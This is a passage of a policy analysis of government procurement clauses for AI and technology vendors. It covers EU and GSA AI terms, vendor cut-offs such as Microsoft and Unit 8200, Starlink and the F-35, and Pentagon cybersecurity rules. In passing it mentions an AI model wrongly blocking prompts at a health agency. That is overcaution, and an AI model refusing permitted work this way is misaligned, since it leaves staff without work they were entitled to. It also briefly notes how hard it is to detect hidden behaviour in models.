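Public buyers in the European Union can use a set of model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own suppliers. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems. Both are voluntary and are meant to be annexed to a contract that covers matters such as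 payment, liability and intellectual property.

The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records of the data used to build it, and provide technical documentation and logs. It must also make human oversight possible and reach agreed levels of accuracy, robustness and security. If the supplier breaks a promise, the buyer can use its rights under the contract without waiting for a regulator to act.

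Under the European clauses, the supplier must give the buyer the information it needs to check compliance and cooperate with audits by the buyer or an auditor the buyer appoints. The supplier must also help the buyer explain to an affected person how the system reached a result. GSA's drafts require a record of the system's steps for the government, but they don't entitle someone who was refused a benefit to an explanation. The European clauses also provide for the buyer to put information about the system in a public register, which is closer to a right to publish than anything in GSA's drafts.

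GSA's testing right is more practical for language models than a formal audit. An agency can run thousands of questions overnight without asking permission, whereas an audit takes time to arrange and may not happen more than once during a contract. The European clauses don't include a political test of the model's answers, though assessing accuracy and bias still requires judgment.

A small European supplier faces the same difficulty as the 200-person firm, because it would be promising documentation for a model that another company trained. Unlike the American firm, it can cite the AI Act, which obliges developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. That information may still fall short of what the buyer's contract requires.

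### California's disclosure form

California requires companies bidding for state contracts to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, including AI from subcontractors, and to fill in a factsheet (form STD 1000). The state can then add special terms or reject the bid if it finds the risk unacceptable.

After the award, a contractor that introduces generative AI, or discovers some it had not reported, must file the form again. If the new AI materially affects the product's function, its risk or the contractor's performance, the state can order the contractor to stop using it until officials approve it. Failing to disclose can be grounds for immediate termination.

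Audit rights over AI are useful only if the agency knows it has bought AI, which it may not. A company that sells scheduling software, for example, can add a chatbot in a routine update. A disclosure form addresses this problem, but unlike GSA's testing provision, it depends on the vendor's own answers. An official can learn from the form that a product contains a model and what the model is for, but only a test will show how often the model is wrong.

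### Do agencies use these rights?

There is little evidence on whether agencies use their audit rights, and the clearest example predates today's language models. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) let airlines photograph travellers for its facial recognition system, restricted how they could keep or use the pictures, and could audit them for compliance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that by May 2020 CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners. The airlines were partners, not vendors, but a largely unused audit right is just as weak in a vendor contract.

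GAO reported a related failure in 2025. The Internal Revenue Service relies on ID.me, a private company, to verify taxpayers' identities online. The IRS received performance data from the company but could not show that it had set its own measurable goals for the service. Without such goals, an agency can see whether performance has changed but not whether the vendor has done what the public needs.

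Testing seems to be more common than auditing, at least at agencies with the staff to do it, such as the Pentagon, which tests new versions of Claude. The wrongly blocked prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came to light during ordinary work rather than testing. GSA suspended Claude in February 2026 because of the president's order, not because of a test.

GSA's clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by early December, and no suspension, termination or test result under it appears to have become public. Agencies have some reason to avoid thorough testing, because it takes skilled people and an official who finds a serious fault may have to replace a tool that colleagues use every day. A contract can counter this by allowing renewal only if the agency tests the product by a set date and it reaches a set score.

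## Earlier disputes over vendor control of cloud services and weapons

Vendors and governments have been about equally poor at checking on each other. Disputes over cloud storage, satellite internet, fighter jets and ordinary military equipment, most of which predate the Anthropic case, show who noticed a problem and who could act on it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's Ministry of Defense bought Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as an ordinary commercial customer. According to Microsoft (2025), the ministry had to follow the same acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct as other customers. Both documents forbid customers from harming people in ways the law prohibits, and Microsoft says its standard terms also prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Anthropic loosened its policy for military customers, but Microsoft describes no such exception for Israel.

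In 2022 Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources cited in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) said the unit's own computers could not hold the calls of a whole population. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) reports that sources from the unit also said the recordings had helped it plan airstrikes and justify arrests.

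According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), AP and The Guardian both published reports in 2025 on the Israeli military's use of Azure. Microsoft reviewed the relationship and announced in May that it had found no breach of its terms. On August 6 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets described the archive of phone calls. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

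Microsoft's privacy commitments barred it from opening the ministry's files for this review, so the investigators read the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Records like these can show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether the stored files contain phone calls from Gaza.

Microsoft's review found evidence about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services that supported parts of The Guardian's account. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information "we could not access". Microsoft seems to have used its own records to confirm an allegation that it would not have discovered from those records alone.

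Some of Microsoft's employees apparently knew more than its headquarters did. According to IHRB, engineers in Israel, including former members of the unit, helped build a separate area of Azure to the unit's specifications. Executives later had to consider whether staff in Israel had concealed information during the first review. Microsoft did not accuse them of this in its public report, but it promised to look more closely at how it manages security clearances in some countries. An employee with a foreign clearance may be legally unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. OpenAI's cleared engineers could have the same problem inside the Pentagon.

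Microsoft ran the servers, so it could cut off the services without anyone's help. It discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. But seven weeks passed between the article and the announcement. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's story, reports that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes.

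Intelligence sources said the unit planned to send the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, cites press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" a transfer to a competitor. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the data arrived at Amazon.

Israeli officials told local newspapers that they had backed up the data and lost no military capability. A U.S. criminal case suggests they did lose access to some files. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, published in October 2026, cites court filings about recordings of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had collected 50 recordings and given six to the FBI. It then told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals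 since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the accounts.

The defendant has asked the court to stop the authentication of the six recordings. This account comes from a small outlet, and the files may still exist. If the account is right, the cut-off came too late to keep the unit from moving most of its archive, yet it deprived prosecutors in another country of evidence they wanted.

Microsoft still sells the ministry other software and cybersecurity services. In its final report, from June 2026, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, review its policies regularly as circumstances change, and give employees more guidance. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through a new section of an internal website. The general manager of Microsoft Israel has left, and the French subsidiary now oversees the Israeli one, according to IHRB.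 None of these changes lets Microsoft see what customers store, so it will still depend on others to report misuse.

Some investors want Microsoft to do more on human rights. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks work. IPJC (2026), a religious social-justice organisation, argues in a new proposal that the checks failed, since a newspaper rather than Microsoft found the misuse.

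### Project Nimbus

Israel signed its Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon in 2021, four years before Microsoft's cut-off. The $1.2 billion deal gives Israeli government agencies, including the military, cloud and AI services for at least seven years. According to a 63-page government overview quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), the companies' usual terms do not apply. The deal instead uses "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel's finance ministry keeps confidential.

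The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, describes leaked documents, including a final version of the contract. The contract lets Israel use any service the companies offer, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This amounts to an "any lawful use" clause, with Israeli law as the standard. A separate document also excludes "permitted use" rules for outside software that agencies can buy through a Nimbus marketplace, so a small software company's own usage policy could be overridden along with Google's.

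The contract also bars Google and Amazon from suspending service, even if Israel violates their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that cut off service would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or European courts might push the companies to leave.

Google's spokespeople, however, said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus had agreed to the company's terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and an executive told employees the same. Yet in December 2020, before Google won the deal, one of its lawyers had warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract", that Israel could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the permitted uses. Google's public statements could be accurate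 if the adjusted terms closely resemble its ordinary ones, but the known details of the contract make that unlikely.

Amazon says it has no "visibility into" its customers' workloads, so it would probably learn of misuse much as Microsoft did. A foreign court might learn more by ordering a company to hand over data. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer.

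The leaked contract has a way around such secrecy. Within 24 hours of handing over data under a gag order, the company must pay Israel a sum that identifies the country by its telephone code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 Italy (+39). If that signal would violate the order, the company pays 100,000 shekels. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, and neither answered questions about whether it had used the code.

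Technically, Google and Amazon could presumably disable Israel's accounts as easily as Microsoft did, but they have promised not to. In April, the digital rights group EFF complained in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that both companies had refused to act on the risks. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon after Microsoft cut it off, the business went to a vendor that had given up its right to do the same.

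### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began supplying Ukraine with Starlink satellite internet within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Donors, foreign governments and private buyers paid for the terminals under various arrangements. Starlink's standard terms, as the press quoted them in early 2023, described it as a commercial product not designed or intended for weapons. That wording describes the product and, like the "should not" in Google's Pentagon deal, is not a clear promise by the customer.

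In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and they lost their Starlink connection. Starlink coverage had never been on there, and Elon Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the government's permission. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) stated that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, but Isaacson soon corrected this.

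On the corrected account of the Crimea episode, SpaceX declined to extend service, though people often cite the episode as proof that a vendor can switch off a service in the middle of a battle. Reuters described a closer example in July 2025, reporting that Musk had ordered engineers to cut existing coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost communications. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate.

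SpaceX can tell roughly where a terminal is because a satellite has to aim its signal there. A terminal crossing the Black Sea towards a naval base would look suspicious even if SpaceX could not read its messages. The Ukrainians asked for coverage near Crimea, so SpaceX didn't need to infer their intentions from a terminal's movements. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

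SpaceX decided where Starlink worked, and Ukraine had no contract strong enough to make it change those decisions. The Pentagon partly addressed this problem in June 2023, when it announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. It withheld the terms, but the New York Times reported the next month that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon set where they would work inside Ukraine. Thousands of other terminals remained under the earlier arrangements. SpaceX still ran the satellites, so the Pentagon had presumably bought a right to instruct SpaceX rather than separate technical control.

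After Isaacson's book appeared, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial services would be available in wartime. That month, the Space Force signed a contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink.

### The F-35

Foreign air forces buy the F-35 fighter through the US government as well as from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The US government's standard terms for arms sales let it suspend or cancel undelivered items when the national interest requires. Buyers also accept limits on how they use the weapons and need American permission to pass them on.

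In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and people in Europe began asking whether it could disable their F-35s with a kill switch. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed, and the Belgian and Swiss authorities also rejected the idea. No public evidence contradicts them, but most buyers cannot fully check the denial because the United States has kept the aircraft's most sensitive source code from its partners.

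The United States can also learn about foreign fleets from the software that manages their maintenance. Several partner countries objected that an earlier version sent more information to Lockheed's American servers than they wanted to share, and the programme developed a way for them to filter what was sent.

The United States could eventually ground a foreign F-35 fleet without a kill switch, by withholding updates. The F-35 identifies enemy radars and missiles by comparing their signals with a library called a mission data file, and most foreign users rely on laboratories in the United States to prepare theirs. Without an updated file, the jet still flies but may fail to recognise a new threat. The United States also supplies the jet's software updates.

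Spare parts would probably be the tightest constraint. F-35 operators draw them from a shared pool, and even the US military does not have enough. The Government Accountability Office found that only about 55 percent of the US military's F-35s could perform at least one of their missions in March 2023, partly because of parts and repair delays. An air force cut off from the pool could keep some jets flying for a while by taking parts from its other jets.

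Turkey is the clearest example of a buyer losing the F-35. In 2019 the United States expelled it from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, and its first jets were already in Arizona for pilot training, but they never left the United States. The expulsion also hurt the remaining partners, because the programme had to find new suppliers for more than 900 parts made by Turkish companies.

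The 2025 scare made some governments reconsider the aircraft. Canada ordered a review of its purchase, and Portugal's defence minister cited unpredictable American policy as a reason for caution. Israel, which has more influence in Washington than most buyers, had reduced its dependence years earlier by negotiating permission to install some of its own electronics and do more of its own maintenance.

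### The US military's "right to repair"

The US military depends on its own suppliers in a similar way. Under Pentagon contract rules, the government's rights to technical data, such as drawings and repair instructions, depend largely on who paid to develop the equipment. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use the data as it likes and give it to another repair company. If the manufacturer paid, the government's rights are much narrower. If they shared the cost, the government usually gets rights somewhere in between.

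As an exception, the government normally gets broad rights to data needed for operation and maintenance, whoever paid. The exception doesn't cover detailed manufacturing data, which a serious repair may require. A right to use data is also of little value if the contract didn't require the manufacturer to deliver it. An office that fails to buy the drawings with the equipment may have to pay for them years later, when there is only one seller.

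Navy Secretary John Phelan told senators in June 2025 that six of the eight ovens on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* were out of order, and that sailors had to wait for the contractor even though they could have made the repairs themselves.

The manufacturer of a Navy oven can see very little of how the Navy uses it and cannot switch it off. Its power comes from controlling repairs, because equipment eventually breaks and the manufacturer has the drawings, diagnostic software and parts needed to fix it. It can use this power without refusing an order or objecting to a mission.

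In April 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to put right-to-repair terms into its contracts. That summer, the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026 both contained right-to-repair provisions. Manufacturers lobbied against them, and negotiators removed them from the final text in December.

The issue returned in the bill for fiscal year 2027. D'Urso (2026) reports in *FY27 NDAA Advances* that in June the House Armed Services Committee approved measures to give military personnel and repair depots better access to technical data. Supporters expect lower costs and faster repairs in the field, while manufacturers say the reform could endanger their intellectual property. The measures could still fail, as the previous year's provisions did after getting further. The 2027 bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

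### How the misuse came to light

Microsoft was the only vendor in the five disputes to conclude that a government had broken its terms, and it did not reach that conclusion through routine contract monitoring. IHRB credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than internal criticism. The Guardian's own account gives employees and investors a larger role, because their pressure preceded the decision. Protesters had occupied Smith's office in late August.

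Microsoft seems to have needed precise information to find the problem. Employees had been objecting for months, but the May review found nothing wrong. Protests can make a company willing to investigate, but investigators also need to know which account to examine. The August article named a unit, a type of data and a country where Microsoft stored it. Microsoft said at the time that the article raised "additional and precise allegations", and its accountants and lawyers now knew what to look for.

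Most of what the public knows about Nimbus and the Pentagon's Starlink terms also came from journalists and leaked documents. A vendor that relies on such disclosures gets an early warning only if someone close to the customer is willing to talk. Unit 8200 had used Azure for about three years before the decisive article appeared.

Berger, a former lawyer in Israel's state attorney's office, still thinks vendors could be a useful check on surveillance. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and he doubts that internal watchdogs will restrain an intelligence service under pressure after a disastrous failure. Technology companies are outside the government's chain of command. But he also asks how well placed they are to judge such programmes. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to storing the recordings, it might also have to consider how intelligence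 officers use ordinary software such as Excel.

### Did buyers remove the vendor's right to cut them off?

The Pentagon's 2023 Starlink contract is the best example of a buyer responding to a vendor's refusal. It came nine months after the Crimea episode and reportedly let the Pentagon, instead of SpaceX, decide where the terminals would work, which was the decision in dispute. Even here, the link between the refusal and the contract is an inference, because the Pentagon has not published the terms or its reasons for them.

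Nimbus is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Israel negotiated the ban on suspension before Microsoft had suspended anything. Israeli officials foresaw the risk of suspension and addressed it while several companies were still bidding. F-35 buyers could not remove the US government's power by changing the contract, so the most worried of them considered other aircraft.

Berger predicts that if more companies cut off security agencies, those agencies may avoid private firms altogether, especially foreign ones. Unit 8200's reported plan to move from one American company to another suggests that doing so will be difficult. The unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store the calls itself.

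### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A buyer can check most of these products more easily than an AI model. A soldier can take a Starlink terminal to a location and see whether it connects. A storage service returns a file regardless of what it contains, but a language model may answer one question and refuse another that looks almost identical.

The F-35 is a closer parallel to an AI model, because its software is also hard for a buyer to inspect. Pilots can test how the jet flies and fights, but no number of flights would reveal a hidden command that only the seller knows. The Pentagon has a similar problem detecting secret behaviour in a model, though test prompts cost far less than test flights.

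Misuse of a model may also be harder to detect from the vendor's accounts. Storing thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre shows up on a bill, but an analyst who asks a model to profile a hundred political activists might use no more computing power than a colleague summarising reports. Microsoft's way of investigating without reading content could perhaps detect the profiling of millions of people, but it would probably miss a smaller project.

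A fleet without spare parts shrinks month by month, but an AI model does not wear out after delivery. The leverage a developer gains by withholding the next version therefore depends on how fast models improve and whether a competitor will sell a better one.

Replacing an AI model can also take longer than replacing cloud storage. Any large cloud can store audio files, so Unit 8200 could copy its recordings within days. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, because other models behave differently and staff had to move their work to new systems. An AI vendor that withdraws may therefore cause more disruption at first than Microsoft did, even if the customer ends up doing the same thing with another vendor's model.

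## Cybersecurity clauses: what a decade of regulation by contract shows

The disputes over cloud storage, satellites and weapons each involved a handful of contracts, many of them secret. Cybersecurity offers a much larger test of what contract terms can do. The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). It has put the same public clause into its contracts for about a decade, and auditors and prosecutors have checked whether companies complied. No general US statute sets out how private firms must secure their computers, so for many defence suppliers this clause has been the main rule.

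### The clause and its 110 controls

The clause, number 252.204-7012 in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, protects "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified material such as engineering drawings. The Pentagon settled the main terms in October 2016 and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.

A contractor that keeps such information on its own network must implement the 110 security requirements in Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Most are concrete. For example, staff must prove their identity in two ways when they log in, and accounts must lock after repeated failed attempts. NIST breaks the requirements into 320 smaller statements that an assessor can mark as met or not met.

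Contractors must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, the same deadline as in GSA's AI clause. They must also hand over any malicious software they isolate. Prime contractors must pass these duties down to subcontractors that handle the information. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

Under the 72-hour rule, companies can report only the break-ins they notice. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) counted 126 contractors that had reported incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. At the time, more than 12,000 contractors had Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. Break-ins may have been rare, but the rest of the audit makes it more likely that many companies failed to detect or report them.

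### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting promises

At first, a company promised to comply by signing the contract, and the Pentagon seldom checked. The inspector general selected 26 of the 12,075 larger contractors for the 2019 audit. Seventeen dropped out, for reasons such as expired contracts or keeping the information on government networks. The auditors examined the other nine and found deficiencies such as weak passwords, missing login checks and known vulnerabilities left unfixed.

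Nine companies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the auditors did not choose them by a statistical method. Still, if half of all contractors had been fully compliant, a random sample of nine would have had only about a 1 in 500 chance (0.5⁹) of including no compliant company. A 2022 audit of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

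The 2019 audit was almost as critical of the Pentagon. Its contracting offices had no process for checking that contractors had the controls, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information. In one case, classified information remained on a commercial cloud for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible Pentagon agency acted promptly.

From November 30, 2020, the Pentagon required contractors to score their own cybersecurity and enter the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. A low score did not automatically bar a company from winning a contract, but bidders did not want to show one to a customer, and few officials checked the scores.

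GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes a remark that when government assessors check a high score, they may lower it by 100 or 150 points. This is anecdotal and covers only the companies they happened to visit, but it is consistent with the audits.

### Outside assessment, and its suspension

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), prompted by a 2019 order from Congress to create a consistent security framework for defence suppliers. For most companies, CMMC requires proof that they have implemented the existing controls but adds no new ones.

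Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements, and companies assess their own compliance. Level 2 covers the 110 controls, and companies with defence-related information were to hire an accredited outside firm to assess them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programmes, and government assessors check compliance. The Pentagon planned to introduce the levels over three years.

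| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 | On hold |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC terms in all covered contracts | On hold |

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly, in a memorandum quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). The 110 controls and the self-assessments stayed in force.

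Part of the problem was a shortage of assessors. By December 2025 the country had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. The Pentagon had estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment. Once the programme was fully running, each firm would have had to complete about 280 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. Pentagon officials told GAO that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance.

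Officials put more weight on cost. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2, including about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. CSIS attributes much of the difference to the cost of implementing the controls, which the Pentagon left out because contractors had been required to implement them since 2017.

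A small company that faces a bill of half a million dollars has therefore probably not been meeting the requirements already in its contracts. That weakens the case against outside assessment, since the assessor's fee is only about five percent of the larger estimate. But a company bidding for its first defence contract still has to pay the cost before earning anything. Prime contractors have added to the burden and extended the requirement too far by demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that handle no protected information, in case they handle some later.

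The Pentagon asked companies for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports Davies's statement that over half supported the pause. Their support is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes a Federal News Network investigation of internal Pentagon summaries covering 997 responses. Many respondents complained about software licences, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and only some mentioned assessment fees.

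A task force has since outlined possible changes, including clearer guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of Phase 2. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have approved any of them or set a new date.

### Has security improved?

There is good evidence that companies broke the clause, but much less evidence on whether the clause made anyone safer. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's plans for CMMC and interviewed officials, but did not test any contractor's network. The inspector general's audits examined networks, but they covered few companies and did not compare them with similar firms without the clause.

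The Pentagon seems unsure which controls matter. It asked industry which ones "deliver meaningful risk reduction", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). It would have been more useful to collect that evidence before making thousands of companies implement all 110 controls.

Surveys of contractors are more plentiful but harder to trust. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two from August 2026, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell products or services for meeting the rules, so they benefit when contractors worry that they can't prove compliance. A third survey, by Redspin, which sells certification assessments, found that most respondents had a Level 2 certification or were still working towards one (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase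 2 Pause*).

These companies may be reporting honestly, but contractors who answer a compliance vendor's survey are probably more interested in compliance than the average supplier. They are also describing their own security, the same weakness that made the self-reported scores unreliable.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act backs the clause with a strong sanction that does not depend on assessors. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't escape liability by deliberately not checking whether its claim is true.

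Insiders can also enforce the act. An employee who knows of a fraud can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf, and the government then investigates and decides whether to join the case. If the case succeeds, the employee receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents such employees. The reward gives employees who can see the network a reason to report fraud.

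The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could affect the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government knows of a violation and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that keeps paying despite known breaches of a clause can therefore make later breaches harder to punish.

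### The MORSECORP settlement

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required all 110 controls. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

On this scale a company can lose at most 313 points. A score of 104 means it has lost six, possibly for as few as two missing controls. A score of −142 means it has lost 252, or about 80 percent of the maximum. The two scores are 18 months apart, and the settlement does not establish what an accurate score would have been in 2021. But MORSECORP admitted that from January 2018 to February 2023 it had not implemented all the controls, including some whose absence could lead to "significant exploitation of the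 network".

MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had filed a complaint under the False Claims Act, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

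MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000, or 18.5 percent. The Department of Justice did not allege that anyone had stolen data from the company's network. The company had to pay because it had claimed money while knowing that it had not met the contracts' security terms, so prosecutors could bring a case without a break-in.

The consultant found the problem, but the government apparently learned of it only because an insider came forward. An outside assessment under CMMC would have gone into the Pentagon's records even if no one at the company had been willing to sue. It could also have caught an honest mistake, which the False Claims Act does not punish.

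Few of the industry's 200,000 companies have faced this sanction. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the case as the ninth cybersecurity settlement under an initiative the Justice Department announced in 2021, and puts the two largest at about $11 million each. Even so, a manager who is about to sign a false score has to consider that any colleague who knows the real one could report it.

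Ramish and Prince, two lawyers who advise contractors, argue that the suspension of Phase 2 may increase a contractor's legal risk, because without an outside assessor's certificate its own statements will face more scrutiny. That gives careful companies another reason to score themselves honestly. It probably has less effect on a company that has never examined its network closely and employs nobody who would report it.

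### The software attestation, 2022 to 2026

The White House tried a lighter version of the same idea for software. After Russian hackers got into several federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds' widely used network-management software, President Biden ordered new security standards for software the government buys. In September 2022 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to use software only from producers that attested in writing that they followed secure development practices. The practices, which came from NIST, included protecting the computers used to build the software and checking the code for vulnerabilities.

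The government did not publish the standard form until March 2024. A company official signed it, usually without attaching evidence. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the government to start collecting and checking evidence. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June 2025, before it took effect. In January 2026 OMB also withdrew the general requirement to use the form, arguing that it put paperwork ahead of real security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

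The requirement was in practical use for less than two years. OMB may have been right that the signatures did little for security, but nobody seems to have published a study that settles the question. Companies that had spent money to meet the standard lost much of their commercial advantage over competitors that had waited.

A memorandum is an especially weak basis for a rule, because later officials can withdraw it with another memorandum. A formal regulation should be harder to reverse, and the 2016 clause has survived several changes of administration. But the Pentagon stopped CMMC's outside assessments at once, even though it had put CMMC into formal regulations. Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that officials had to remove the requirement from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts by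 the next renewal or scheduled amendment. The Pentagon took the regulation's main requirement out of contracts without repealing the regulation.

### What would work for AI

Much of the 2016 clause could apply to AI companies with little change. A developer that stores an agency's prompts needs secure logins and activity logs like any other contractor. But the clause exempts off-the-shelf products, which would be a problem because agencies often buy AI models that way.

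The most useful terms for the model itself would be as concrete as the cybersecurity controls. A contract could require a developer to run a named test before each release, keep the results and report any drop below an agreed score. An assessor can check whether the developer did these things. If the developer, to get paid, falsely certifies that it ran a test, the False Claims Act already applies, and an engineer on its safety team could sue as a whistleblower, as Berich did at MORSECORP. The engineer would find it much harder to prove that the developer broke a promise to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy.

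Outside assessment may be easier to organise for AI in one respect, because only a few developers train the leading models that agencies use, whereas CMMC needed enough assessors for tens of thousands of companies. But the assessors would need much rarer skills, and a three-year certificate would soon be out of date for a product that changes every few months. Davies similarly criticised CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time.

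A list of controls is much harder to write for AI models than for networks. Security specialists broadly agree that a network should require a second proof of identity, and an assessor can check whether it does. Nobody has an equivalent list for how a model should behave. NIST's framework for managing AI risks, published in 2023, is voluntary and mostly describes processes for organisations to follow. If a model refuses 9,990 out of 10,000 dangerous requests, there is no accepted standard for deciding whether it passes, and the result may depend on who wrote the requests. An agency could still set its own threshold for a particular job, such as the error rate it will tolerate in a benefits chatbot, but each agency would have to defend its number.

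The cybersecurity clauses also don't help with the limits that Anthropic wanted, because they bind only the vendor. The 2019 audit found that Pentagon offices had failed to mark protected documents or tell contractors what needed protecting, but the auditors could only recommend improvements. Similarly, the False Claims Act lets an insider sue a company that cheats the government, but an official who saw the Pentagon breach its contract by using a model to profile Americans could not use the act to sue the Pentagon on the vendor's behalf.

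## Contracts compared with statutes

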